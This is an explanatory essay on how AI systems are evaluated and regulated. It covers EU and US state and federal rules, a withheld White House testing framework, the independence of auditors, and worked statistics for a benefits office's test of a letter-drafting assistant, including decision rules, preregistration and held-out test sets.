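Legislators can make evaluation compulsory before there is agreement on a method. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but doesn't specify which benchmark to use or how many test items to include. A developer worried about biological weapons could give the model a multiple-choice exam or watch novices use it for laboratory tasks. Either might satisfy the code if done well, but the two could give very different impressions of the danger. The code also tells developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). Free access makes independent testing cheaper but doesn't determine how the testing should be done.

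The EU tried a more precise approach for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who is eligible for social benefits. An assistant that works out whether a person has a claim is probably high-risk, though one that only drafts letters might not be. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it conforms to the AI Act. For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the Act lets the provider do this internally, although Fortune describes the assessment as external. The technical detail was supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that let a company presume it meets the matching part of the law if it follows them.

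The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the European Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed a delay that November. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers benefits decisions. This is the most direct evidence that slow drafting matters. The EU had the authority to give a standard legal effect, but it still had to postpone the duties because the standards weren't ready.

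US states have started setting their own rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they manage serious risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Under the law, each developer decides which tests its framework needs.

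Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the law as the first in any state to require such audits. Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, explains in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that developers must also write a framework for catastrophic risk, publish it and update it every year. Since each developer writes its own framework, two developers could pass their audits after running quite different tests.

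California and Virginia have started with the organisations that audit AI. One Californian law calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI developers' claims. Another creates a register and bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing AI. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. The Transparency Coalition writes that state lawmakers are using NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 as a baseline. That might make state laws more alike, but the framework covers risk management in general and leaves the choice of tests to its users.

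At the federal level, six companies are supposed to hire outside auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire the auditors and form internal safety teams in the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to do both, and that the standards are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are a company's own procedures for managing risk, so even those standards may not cover how to evaluate a model.

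### The US testing framework that the public can't read

A common method is of limited use if evaluators can't see it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official had declared the framework complete, but the government has not published it.

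Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text of the White House's AI framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce its request, as Allen (2026) explains on the group's website in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework and the legal authority for it.

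The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an unsigned blog post that describes the government's letter, reports that the government withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government relied on exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged or internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

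Keeping some test material secret makes sense because attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test, and a developer could train its model on the tasks. NIST does something similar for less sensitive subjects. Its new AI Technology Evaluation platform grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But basic facts about the framework could be published without revealing any test items. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

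Conner also doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice and describes it as de facto licensing. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Developers may therefore not feel free to decline a test. If so, they would be following a standard that outside experts cannot criticise or adopt.

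Secrecy matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where governments have the strongest reasons both to agree on a method and to hide it. It explains little of the wider fragmentation, because anyone can obtain the main guidance documents, although ISO charges for its own.

### What developers gain from choosing their own tests

Developers can choose among hundreds of benchmarks and publish the ones on which their models do well. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this freedom makes evaluations weak as a form of regulation. New benchmarks keep appearing, and there is little agreement on which suit which purpose. The scores that companies publish then serve both as advertising and as evidence for or against new laws.

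Abdu and Jacobs draw their evidence mainly from what companies and officials say. OpenAI's safety page, for instance, describes the company as "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child protection, bias and elections as examples. Abdu and Jacobs object that such questions are partly political, and that writing a test about elections doesn't make a company an authority on them. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that for cars and aeroplanes, and that governments should fund research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret his testimony as a case for delaying regulation and leaving it to technical experts.

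It might be that, but the statement was also accurate. NTIA, a US government agency with no model to sell, reached much the same view in 2024, and so did NIST in its outline. Quotations like these show how companies describe evaluation. To find out whether developers hide bad results, someone would need to compare all the tests a company ran with the ones it published, and outsiders rarely have a full list of the tests it ran.

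Developers also sometimes have an interest in a common standard. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that powerful companies sometimes favour complicated standards because smaller rivals struggle to meet them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those converging on independent verification. Self-interest may lead a large developer to shape a standard instead of resisting it, which is a reason to check who sits on the drafting committee.

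### Who would check the auditors

If companies shouldn't choose their own tests, someone has to decide who may test them. Commenters on the NTIA report were already asking for auditors to be accredited in 2024, and NTIA recorded the idea of an oversight board modelled on the one for financial auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) turns this into a detailed proposal for Congress to create a clearinghouse that oversees firms that audit AI. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse would also assign the auditor for each audit, which goes further than the usual practice in finance, where a company picks its own accredited auditor. The proposal relies on private firms partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court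 decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

Epoch AI tests released models without being chosen by their developers, and government institutes run tests too, so the memo overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. But without the developer's cooperation, outsiders can seldom test a model before release, when an audit could still change the decision to release it.

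Assigning auditors would remove one pressure on them, the hope of repeat business from a satisfied client. But developers opt in, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless a law or its customers required it to take part. Accreditation also certifies the auditor rather than the test, so two accredited firms could examine the same model with different methods and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

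*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, observes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a developer might point to a successful audit after its model had caused a kind of harm that the auditor never looked for. Even an auditor with full access to a company can run a poor test, a problem reflected in the title of a Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

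Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter says that AI developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it, and that the organisation's pay must not depend on what it finds. It also says companies should bring in several organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. Even without a common method, readers could then see how much the choice of evaluator mattered.

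*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed independence standard. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and the standard doesn't expressly prevent a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also can't remove an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will end its access to future models. In one of Bak-Coleman's invented cases, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister, then tests the company's model while she is offering him a job there at four times his salary.

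A stricter rule could exclude many people with the skills to test advanced models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. That is a reason to allow some flexibility about past jobs, but not to ignore a job offer made during the test.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House accord. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the government required accreditation. The question is still fair because the accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes first, and the companies will need some way to choose them.

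### Whether there should be a single standard

People who want common standards mostly want to compare results. If two suppliers each advertise 95% accuracy on their own tests, the benefits office learns little about which assistant is better. Auditors also need criteria to audit against. NTIA's *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024) quotes the software company Salesforce, which argued that standard definitions and methods would make audits more consistent, and the Center for Audit Quality, which wanted safety standards that auditors could use as criteria. The Federation of American Scientists draws a comparison with cars, where buyers trust crash tests because someone other than the manufacturer runs them.

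The best reply is that researchers can check a crash test against injuries in real crashes, whereas only about half of the AI benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that the test measured what it claimed to measure. If a government made one of the weaker tests compulsory, everyone's scores would be comparable but could all be misleading in the same way, and developers would tune their models to the test. Supporters can answer that the first common standard should cover procedure and reporting, where the methods are more settled, and leave out individual benchmarks.

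In 2024 NTIA took a middle position, concluding that more research was needed to create common evaluation methods, or at least methods whose results people could understand, compare and repeat. Its report also called for the federal government to address risks that cut across sectors, alongside requirements for particular sectors. For the benefits office, the common requirements might include a record of the system version and an estimate of uncertainty, while requirements specific to public services would define a serious error. The policy behind the report relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

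A compromise that combines a shared base with modules for each sector would be difficult to put into practice. Somebody has to write the modules, and it's not always obvious which sector's rules should apply. For example, a letter to the benefits office may raise questions about housing, disability and debt. The more organisations have to accept the base, the less it is likely to require, as with the International Network's eight points.

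Others think that uses differ too much for a common test to be useful. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The office has good reason to agree, since no public benchmark contains its letters or its city's rules. But a supplier to fifty cities could face fifty different tests, and a small city may have nobody who can design one. Cities can also share a procedure even if their local rules differ.

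Abdu and Jacobs are less concerned about the number of standards than about evaluations being treated as if they had the same authority. People trust a formal standard because of how it was drafted. A company can release a benchmark without consulting anyone, and policymakers may still treat the scores as if they reflected a consensus. They write that evaluators in other industries check a product against a standard people have already agreed on, whereas in AI the evaluation comes first and ends up replacing the standard. They want policymakers to reverse that order and give the public a say in both standards and evaluations.

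The strongest objection is the time this would take. If an overview of software testing took more than three years, agreeing on what counts as fair or safe could take many more, and people are already deploying AI systems. NIST would add that a standard written before the methods are mature may lock in the wrong ones. The essay also acknowledges that industry has often had an outsized role in formal standards, and says that making evaluations more like standards would not cure their problems as a tool of governance.

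The order that Abdu and Jacobs propose is easier to follow on a small scale. The benefits office has to decide whether wrongly telling someone they have no claim is worse than wrongly promising them a payment, and by how much. A statistician can't decide that for the office, but claimants and caseworkers could help settle it in an afternoon, before anyone grades a letter.

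## Stating the decision before choosing the test

When planning an evaluation, the office has to decide what it will do with the result, as well as which mistakes matter most. Suppose it keeps 125 of its 500 letters for the final test, and the assistant gets 114 of them right. The score is 91.2%, with a 95% interval from 86.2% to 96.2%. As with the earlier 92%, the assistant passes if only the score has to reach 90%, but fails if the whole interval has to be at or above 90%. If the office hadn't chosen a rule before the test, it could now pick whichever one gave the answer it wanted.

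### From the decision to the rule

The plan starts with the decision and the person who will make it, as in "On 1 March the head of the office will decide whether caseworkers may use the assistant for first drafts, with a caseworker checking each one." The caseworker's check matters because the office might accept an error rate in drafts that it would never accept in letters sent out unread. A goal such as "Find out how good the assistant is" is not enough, because it doesn't name a decision.

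Next, the office asks which results would change that decision. INESIA, the French institute in the International Network, centres its advice on this question. In UK AISI's summary, INESIA also asks what decision the work will inform and for whom. If the head of the office would go ahead at any accuracy above 70%, the office doesn't need to spend a week finding out whether it is 89% or 92%.

INESIA advises running a light test first. Suppose a caseworker grades 20 drafts in a morning and finds 8 wrong. An assistant that was really 90% accurate would do that badly in fewer than one in 2,000 such tests, so the office can stop testing. A good result is weaker evidence, because 20 drafts without a serious error would still be compatible with serious errors in about one draft in seven.

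If the assistant passes the light test, the office defines its construct. The International Network asks evaluators to write a precise working definition, state what it leaves out, and measure any components separately. The office might count a draft as correct only if it gives the right entitlement, amount and appeal deadline under the rules in force on the date of the letter. It could score the three separately and leave out tone. Separate scores would be useful if the assistant got nearly every amount right but often miscalculated deadlines, since a caseworker can check a deadline in seconds.

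The office chooses a type of test only after stating the decision. The Network warns that choosing to automate grading can push evaluators towards properties that a machine can score easily. A program can easily check a date, but not whether a worried claimant would understand the letter, so an office that started with the grading software would probably end up testing dates instead of clarity.

The last step is the decision rule, which states what the office will do for each possible result. It has to be in writing before anyone sees a score.

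### What each rule risks

With 125 letters, the lenient rule (a score of at least 90%) requires 113 correct drafts. The strict rule (the whole interval above 90%) requires 118. Either rule can give the wrong answer by chance. The table shows how often assistants of different true accuracy would pass, assuming that a mistake on one letter doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing the lenient rule | Chance of passing the strict rule |
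|---|---|---|
| 88% | 25% | 1% |
| 92% | 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 99% | 71% |

An assistant with 88% accuracy, which is below the target, has a one in four chance of passing the lenient rule. It would almost never pass the strict rule, but that rule would also reject an assistant with 92% accuracy about four times in five. Testing more letters would make both mistakes less likely. If the office can't get more letters, it has to consider which mistake is worse. When a caseworker checks every draft, wrongly accepting the assistant mainly wastes staff time, so the lenient rule is defensible. The strict rule is safer for letters sent without review.

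The rule can have more than two outcomes. According to IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice*, practitioners usually want enough clarity to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause. The office could adopt the assistant if the whole interval is above 90%, drop it if the whole interval is below 90%, and otherwise run a supervised pilot in one team. Under this rule, a result of 114 would lead to the pilot.

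A rule based on accuracy alone also treats all mistakes alike. The Princeton University researchers object that such scores don't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm. The office's 11 wrong drafts might all misquote a telephone number, or one might tell a disabled claimant that she has no claim. Adding a second condition, such as no wrongful refusals, would only partly solve this, because even if 125 drafts contained none, the system could still wrongly refuse a claim in about one of every 42 letters.

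### An objective or a named decision

Much of the guidance asks for less than a stated decision. In AI 800-2, NIST tells evaluators to define their objectives. The International Network tells them to establish why they are doing the evaluation, and gives two possible reasons: to compare models, or to assess the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks. Both are sensible, but an evaluator could have either reason without anyone facing a decision. NIST's outline for a testing standard adds some structure by deriving requirements from the objectives and then methods from the requirements. It also notes that some things can be tested in theory but not feasibly in practice.

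INESIA's wording is more demanding because it requires both a decision and a person. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends a process with the same requirements. Context specification means asking the people who will use, oversee or be subject to an AI system what matters to them, then turning their answers into constructs that an evaluator can measure. The resulting "context brief" lists the decision points, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot, and the evidence needed for each.

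Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs. Managers ask whether the tool saves their staff time or creates rework, and the brief turns this question into a construct, productivity. It turns the worry that the tool will shift liability to frontline workers into another construct, accountability. The brief also describes how the system's behaviour could lead to each outcome. For instance, a ranking tool might influence recruiters both through its scores and by changing which applications they read first. An evaluator could study the scores in a laboratory but would have to watch recruiters at work to study the effect of reading order.

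An objective such as "measure accuracy on benefits letters" is met whatever the score turns out to be. If the office also names the decision that the score will inform, an outsider can ask what it would have done at 85%. But Holmes and colleagues support their method with an illustration, not a comparison of evaluations planned with and without it. The interviews and workshops may also take more time than a small office has. When evaluators can't reach people directly, Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to do some of this work, but they add that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually takes direct contact. Those are probably what the benefits office most needs to hear about.

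### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages of NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". NIST describes the resulting assessment, also called a TEVV-Athlon, as a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes an example assessment to illustrate the method.

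The benefits office might go through the stages like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The head of the office wants faster replies without more errors, and will decide in March whether to adopt the assistant.
2. **Define and construct.** The office chooses what to measure, perhaps accuracy, harm to claimants and staff time. It plans two Events, a test on the 125 letters and a two-week trial with one team. Its Tools might be a grading sheet and a record of the time spent on each letter.
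3. **Apply and measure.** Caseworkers grade the drafts, and the trial team logs its time.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The office puts the results together and looks for weaknesses in them. The drafts might be 91.2% accurate while caseworkers spend as long checking them as they used to spend writing.

A test on the letters alone would have missed that last problem, which is a good reason to combine methods. Marks reports that NIST recommends doing so and stresses testing in real conditions. However, interpretation is the last of the four stages, after the organisation has seen its data. An office that follows them should still write its decision rule during the first or second, because otherwise it could find reasons to say yes in the fourth.

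The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being useful once people make it their target. A supplier that knows about the 90% rule has a reason to tune its assistant to whatever the office counts as correct. Among other things, Marks would ask about any report what the evaluators didn't test. Goodhart's law is a stronger argument against relying on a single number than against having a rule. The office can tell the supplier its rule and keep the letters private.

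### Writing the plan down in advance

A rule that only the head of the office has seen is easy to change. Preregistration makes this harder, because the evaluator deposits a dated plan before the test and later reports any departures from it. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a preregistration protocol for AI evaluation. The evaluator sets clear goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, and then preregisters before testing. Evaluators can return to an earlier stage if a choice turns out to be wrong, but they have to document and justify the change.

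The protocol borrows from medicine, where most countries require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials and get them approved in advance. Drug companies had an incentive to hide evidence that a treatment didn't work or had side effects, and Carro and colleagues see a similar incentive for AI developers. Recent system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) contain very little about why the developer chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others. The usual justification is that a benchmark is popular. A plan filed in advance would show which tests the developer meant to run, so readers could see if any were missing from the report.

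The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug regulator can refuse a trial with a poor plan, but nobody has to approve the benefits office's plan. Preregistering a bad test also doesn't improve it. Preregistration works less well for an evaluator who already knows how the system performs. A developer could run a benchmark privately, see a good score, and then register a plan to run it. An outside evaluator with no earlier access to the system can't do this as easily.

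The office could follow this practice with almost no effort by emailing its one-page plan to the city's auditor before the first caseworker grades a draft. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol could also serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract, which would suit an office that pays a testing firm to run its evaluations. They wrote the protocol particularly for small and medium-sized teams that lack an established way of running evaluations, and they apply it to six use cases.

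### Which test answers which question

Once the decision is clear, evaluators can rule out some kinds of test. According to the news site ExecutiveGov's account of AI 800-2, automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well when tasks are subjective, change over time or involve a person. The benefits office's work has some features of both. An appeal deadline is verifiable, but the payment rates change every year and a caseworker edits every draft.

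| The office's question | Type of test | How the office could run it | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two assistants drafts more accurately? | Benchmark | Give both the same letters | Whether caseworkers would catch the errors |
| Can a claimant trick the assistant into revealing someone else's file? | Adversarial testing | Pay testers to try | How often real claimants would try or succeed |
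| Do caseworkers send better letters with the assistant than without it? | Human uplift study | Decide at random which letters get a draft | Whether the effect lasts |
| Should every team adopt it? | Field trial | Let one team use it for three months | What caused any change, unless a similar team carries on without it |

Adversarial testing can settle a decision with a single result. If a tester gets hold of another claimant's file, the office shouldn't open the assistant to the public until the supplier has fixed the flaw. A week of failed attempts proves much less, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Paskov, Wei and colleagues add in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that red teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate a system's effects.

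### What a benchmark can't say about people

The score of 91.2% is for the assistant's drafts, but claimants will receive letters that a caseworker has checked. If caseworkers correct most of the errors, the final letters will be better than the drafts. They could also be worse than the letters caseworkers now write themselves, if tired staff approve drafts that merely look right. The office can't learn from the benchmark which will happen, because no caseworker takes part in it.

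When NIST released AI 800-2, it acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NIST's November draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, covers one of them. Measuring uplift requires people and a comparison, which benchmarks normally lack.

To measure uplift, the office could randomly choose which incoming letters caseworkers answer with the assistant's draft and which they answer without it. It would then compare how accurate the replies are and how long they take. Suppose caseworkers get 87% of replies right on their own and the office hopes for 92% with the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need roughly 590 letters in each group, and more if caseworkers differ a lot in skill. That is over nine times as many letters as in the benchmark test, and caseworkers have to answer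 all of them.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies and identified further problems. The 16 studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. During a long study, the developer may update the model, so participants who start late test a different system. People in the group without AI may use it anyway, because so many ordinary programs now include it. Participants' skill with AI also varies and keeps improving. The experts proposed remedies such as fixed versions of models and shared libraries of tasks, but few of them worked in industry, so companies may know of other remedies.

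Researchers can compare two models without including a group that works without AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This would help someone deciding whether to upgrade. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and the result may not carry over from this programming task to writing letters.

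### Whether every evaluation needs a risk model

The International Network's members left this question open. The case for a risk model is strongest when the result is meant to reassure people.

In a 2025 laboratory trial by Active Site, access to AI did not make novices better at practical biology. One possible explanation was tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by working in a laboratory. If that was the whole barrier, better chatbots would change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The trial's result might therefore reassure a government for years if the barrier was tacit knowledge, but only for months if it was incorrect advice. With a risk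 model that listed what a novice needs, including correct advice and practical skill, the government would have known which of these to measure again when new models came out.

A risk model is less useful when nobody is making a claim about harm. If two assistants are equally safe and the office wants the more accurate one, explaining how inaccuracy leads to hardship wouldn't change the test. Writing a risk model as a formality could even do damage by focusing everyone on a harm that was easy to describe. The Network's guidance seems to allow for both situations. When a benchmark is only related to the evaluator's real objective, it recommends using threat models, use cases and expert knowledge to show the connection, but it doesn't require a threat model in every case.

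Whether evaluators need to explain how a score bears on harm should depend on what they claim. They need to if they say that a system is safe or dangerous, but not if they say only that assistant A answered more letters correctly than assistant B. The pathways that Holmes and colleagues ask for would cover both cases, since they connect a system's behaviour to good outcomes as well as bad ones.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a decision to name

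Unlike the benefits office, which has one system and one use, a developer testing a general-purpose model can't list the decisions of millions of possible users. Requiring the developer to name a decision may therefore seem unreasonable.

The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. Paskov and colleagues point out that leading developers have voluntarily committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluations. Such a threshold is a decision rule if the developer says in advance what it will do when a model crosses it, but not if the developer only promises to consider the matter.

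Stating the decision is harder for independent testers, because someone who publishes scores for dozens of models doesn't know who will read the scores or why. Requiring testers to name a single decision would either stop useful work or lead them to invent one. But they can say which decisions a score is fit to inform. A test of difficult science questions could help a laboratory choose between two models for its researchers, but the benefits office would learn almost nothing from it about letters. Although INESIA asks for more than this, readers still get more information than they would from a ranking alone.

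### Who chooses the objectives

Whoever names the decision also influences which harms the evaluation can find. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether several language models showed racial bias in recommending homes to buyers. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups also signed, NFHA wrote that the highest-stakes choices in that work came at the start, in deciding what to measure and why. If nobody considers discrimination at that stage, even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms.

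The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a system responds differently to identical requests from people in different protected groups. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group even if the system treats everyone alike. The groups ask NIST to make these tests an explicit part of setting objectives, to bring legal and compliance staff into the planning, and to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm, which is in effect a decision rule.

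NIST can't make any of this mandatory by itself, and it has other requests to weigh against the letter's. The Princeton researchers want reliability among the standard objectives, and other commenters could make a good case for privacy or accessibility. If NIST accepted every proposal, a small office would face a list too long to follow. Asking which results would change the decision can shorten the list, but only if someone who would notice the harm is among those asking. For example, a manager worried about a backlog may not think of claimants who write in Polish.

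The office could overlook a difference in accuracy between languages if it looked only at the overall score. Suppose 25 of the 125 letters were in Polish, and the assistant got 20 of those right and 94 of the other 100. The overall score is still 114 out of 125, or 91.2%, but accuracy is 80% on the Polish letters and 94% on the rest. With only 25 Polish letters, the interval around the 80% runs from about 64% to 96%, so the office couldn't be confident that the gap was real.

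NFHA's two kinds of discrimination also take different amounts of work to test for. The office could look for disparate treatment by giving the assistant each of the 125 letters twice, changing only the claimant's name. It would need many more Polish letters to find out whether Polish speakers get worse answers, and somebody would have to ask for them before the office assembled its test set.

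## Keeping test data separate from development data

The benefits office keeps only 125 of its 500 letters for the final test because it needs the others to improve the assistant. Staff will try different prompts, compare the drafts and keep whatever works best. If they did this with the test letters, the reported score would probably be too high, even if they graded every draft correctly.

### How picking the best prompt inflates the score

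Suppose the office writes 20 prompts, each of which would get 80% of letters right in the long run, and tries them all on 100 letters. The standard error of each score is 4 points, so by luck some prompts will score in the mid-80s and others in the mid-70s. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87.5% on average, because the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The office would adopt that prompt, report 87.5%, and then get about 80% on next month's letters.

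The real inflation would be smaller because all 20 prompts are tested on the same letters. An easy batch raises every prompt's score, so it gives none of them an advantage. Prompts also tend to fail on the same difficult letters, and only the letters on which their results differ can separate their scores. If any two prompts were both right or both wrong on 90 of the 100 letters, rather than the 68 expected with independent errors, the expected best score would be about 84%.

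*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often 66 programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, were right or wrong on the same images. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This similarity may help explain why ImageNet remained useful for comparing programs after almost a decade of reuse. In earlier work, Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set. Accuracy fell, but the programs that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

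That history is less reassuring for a small test. ImageNet's test had 50,000 images, so the best of 20 equally accurate programs would gain less than half a point by luck. On 125 letters, the best of 20 prompts with 90% accuracy could gain about five points by luck. The effect on the office's decision could be even larger. An assistant with 88% accuracy has a one in four chance of passing the lenient rule on one try, but with 20 independent tries it would almost certainly pass at least once. Overlap between the prompts would only partly reduce that chance.

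Looking at the results between tries can increase the error. Mania and colleagues explain that if someone chooses *k* models before seeing any scores on *n* items, the error in those scores grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow with √(*k* / *n*). Going from 20 tries to 2,000 would multiply the error by about 1.6 under the first formula and by 10 under the second. The faster growth is a worst case that researchers seldom reach. But the office could move towards it by reading each failed draft and adding a sentence to the prompt to fix that letter, until the prompt contained many of the answers to the test.

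Choosing between products has the same effect. If the office tested two equally good assistants on the 125 letters and reported the higher score, luck could add about 1.5 points to it.

### Training, validation and test sets

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem long before prompting, and they usually divide their data into three sets. A program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the training set. Researchers then compare several versions of the model on the validation set and choose one. Finally, they run the chosen version on the test set, which they haven't used for training or choosing. A model can do well on its training set by memorising it, and the best score on the validation set is probably due in small part to luck. The test set gives a fair estimate of the model's performance as long as nobody uses it to make further choices.

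The rule applies even though the office isn't training a model, because picking one of 20 prompts uses the letters as a researcher uses a validation set. A held-out set must therefore consist of test items that stay unseen during development and tuning, and that the evaluator uses only for the reported result.

The International Network considers tuning on the reported items one of the most common and serious mistakes in capability elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets:

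- **Exploratory set:** two to five items, for trying things out by hand and reading the answers.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the items, for the reported result once tuning is complete.

For the office, this could mean using 5 letters for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for measuring the result. The Network asks evaluators to make sure the sets share no data, and to record how and why they allocated the items. If a claimant wrote three times about the same overpayment, all three letters should go into the same set. Otherwise staff could tune the prompt on one letter and then test it on a near copy.

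Tuning is still worthwhile, because an office that did not tune would get an accurate score for a badly set-up assistant. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post about the UK checklist that the Network drew on, cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would.

The held-out letters also stop being held out once staff use the results to change the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets 108 of the 125 right, and staff are unhappy with that score, so they rewrite the prompt and run the test again. The second score is partly a result of tuning on those letters, so the office needs new ones for the retest.

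### What the split costs the benefits office

Holding back only 125 letters makes the result less precise. At 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5.3 points with 125 letters and 3.0 points with 375. This could change the decision, because an assistant with a true accuracy of 95% has a 71% chance of passing the strict rule on 125 letters but about a 98% chance on 375.

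The office could reverse the proportions, using 125 letters for exploration and tuning and 375 to measure the result. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. For example, someone with 50,000 letters would have no reason to tune on 35,000 of them.

A small tuning set is often good enough. If one prompt gets 70% of letters right and another gets 90%, 125 letters will almost certainly show which is better. If they get 89% and 90%, the office may well choose the wrong one, but it loses only one point of accuracy. A small set may not be enough if the office is tuning on many rare kinds of letter, because the set might contain none of them.

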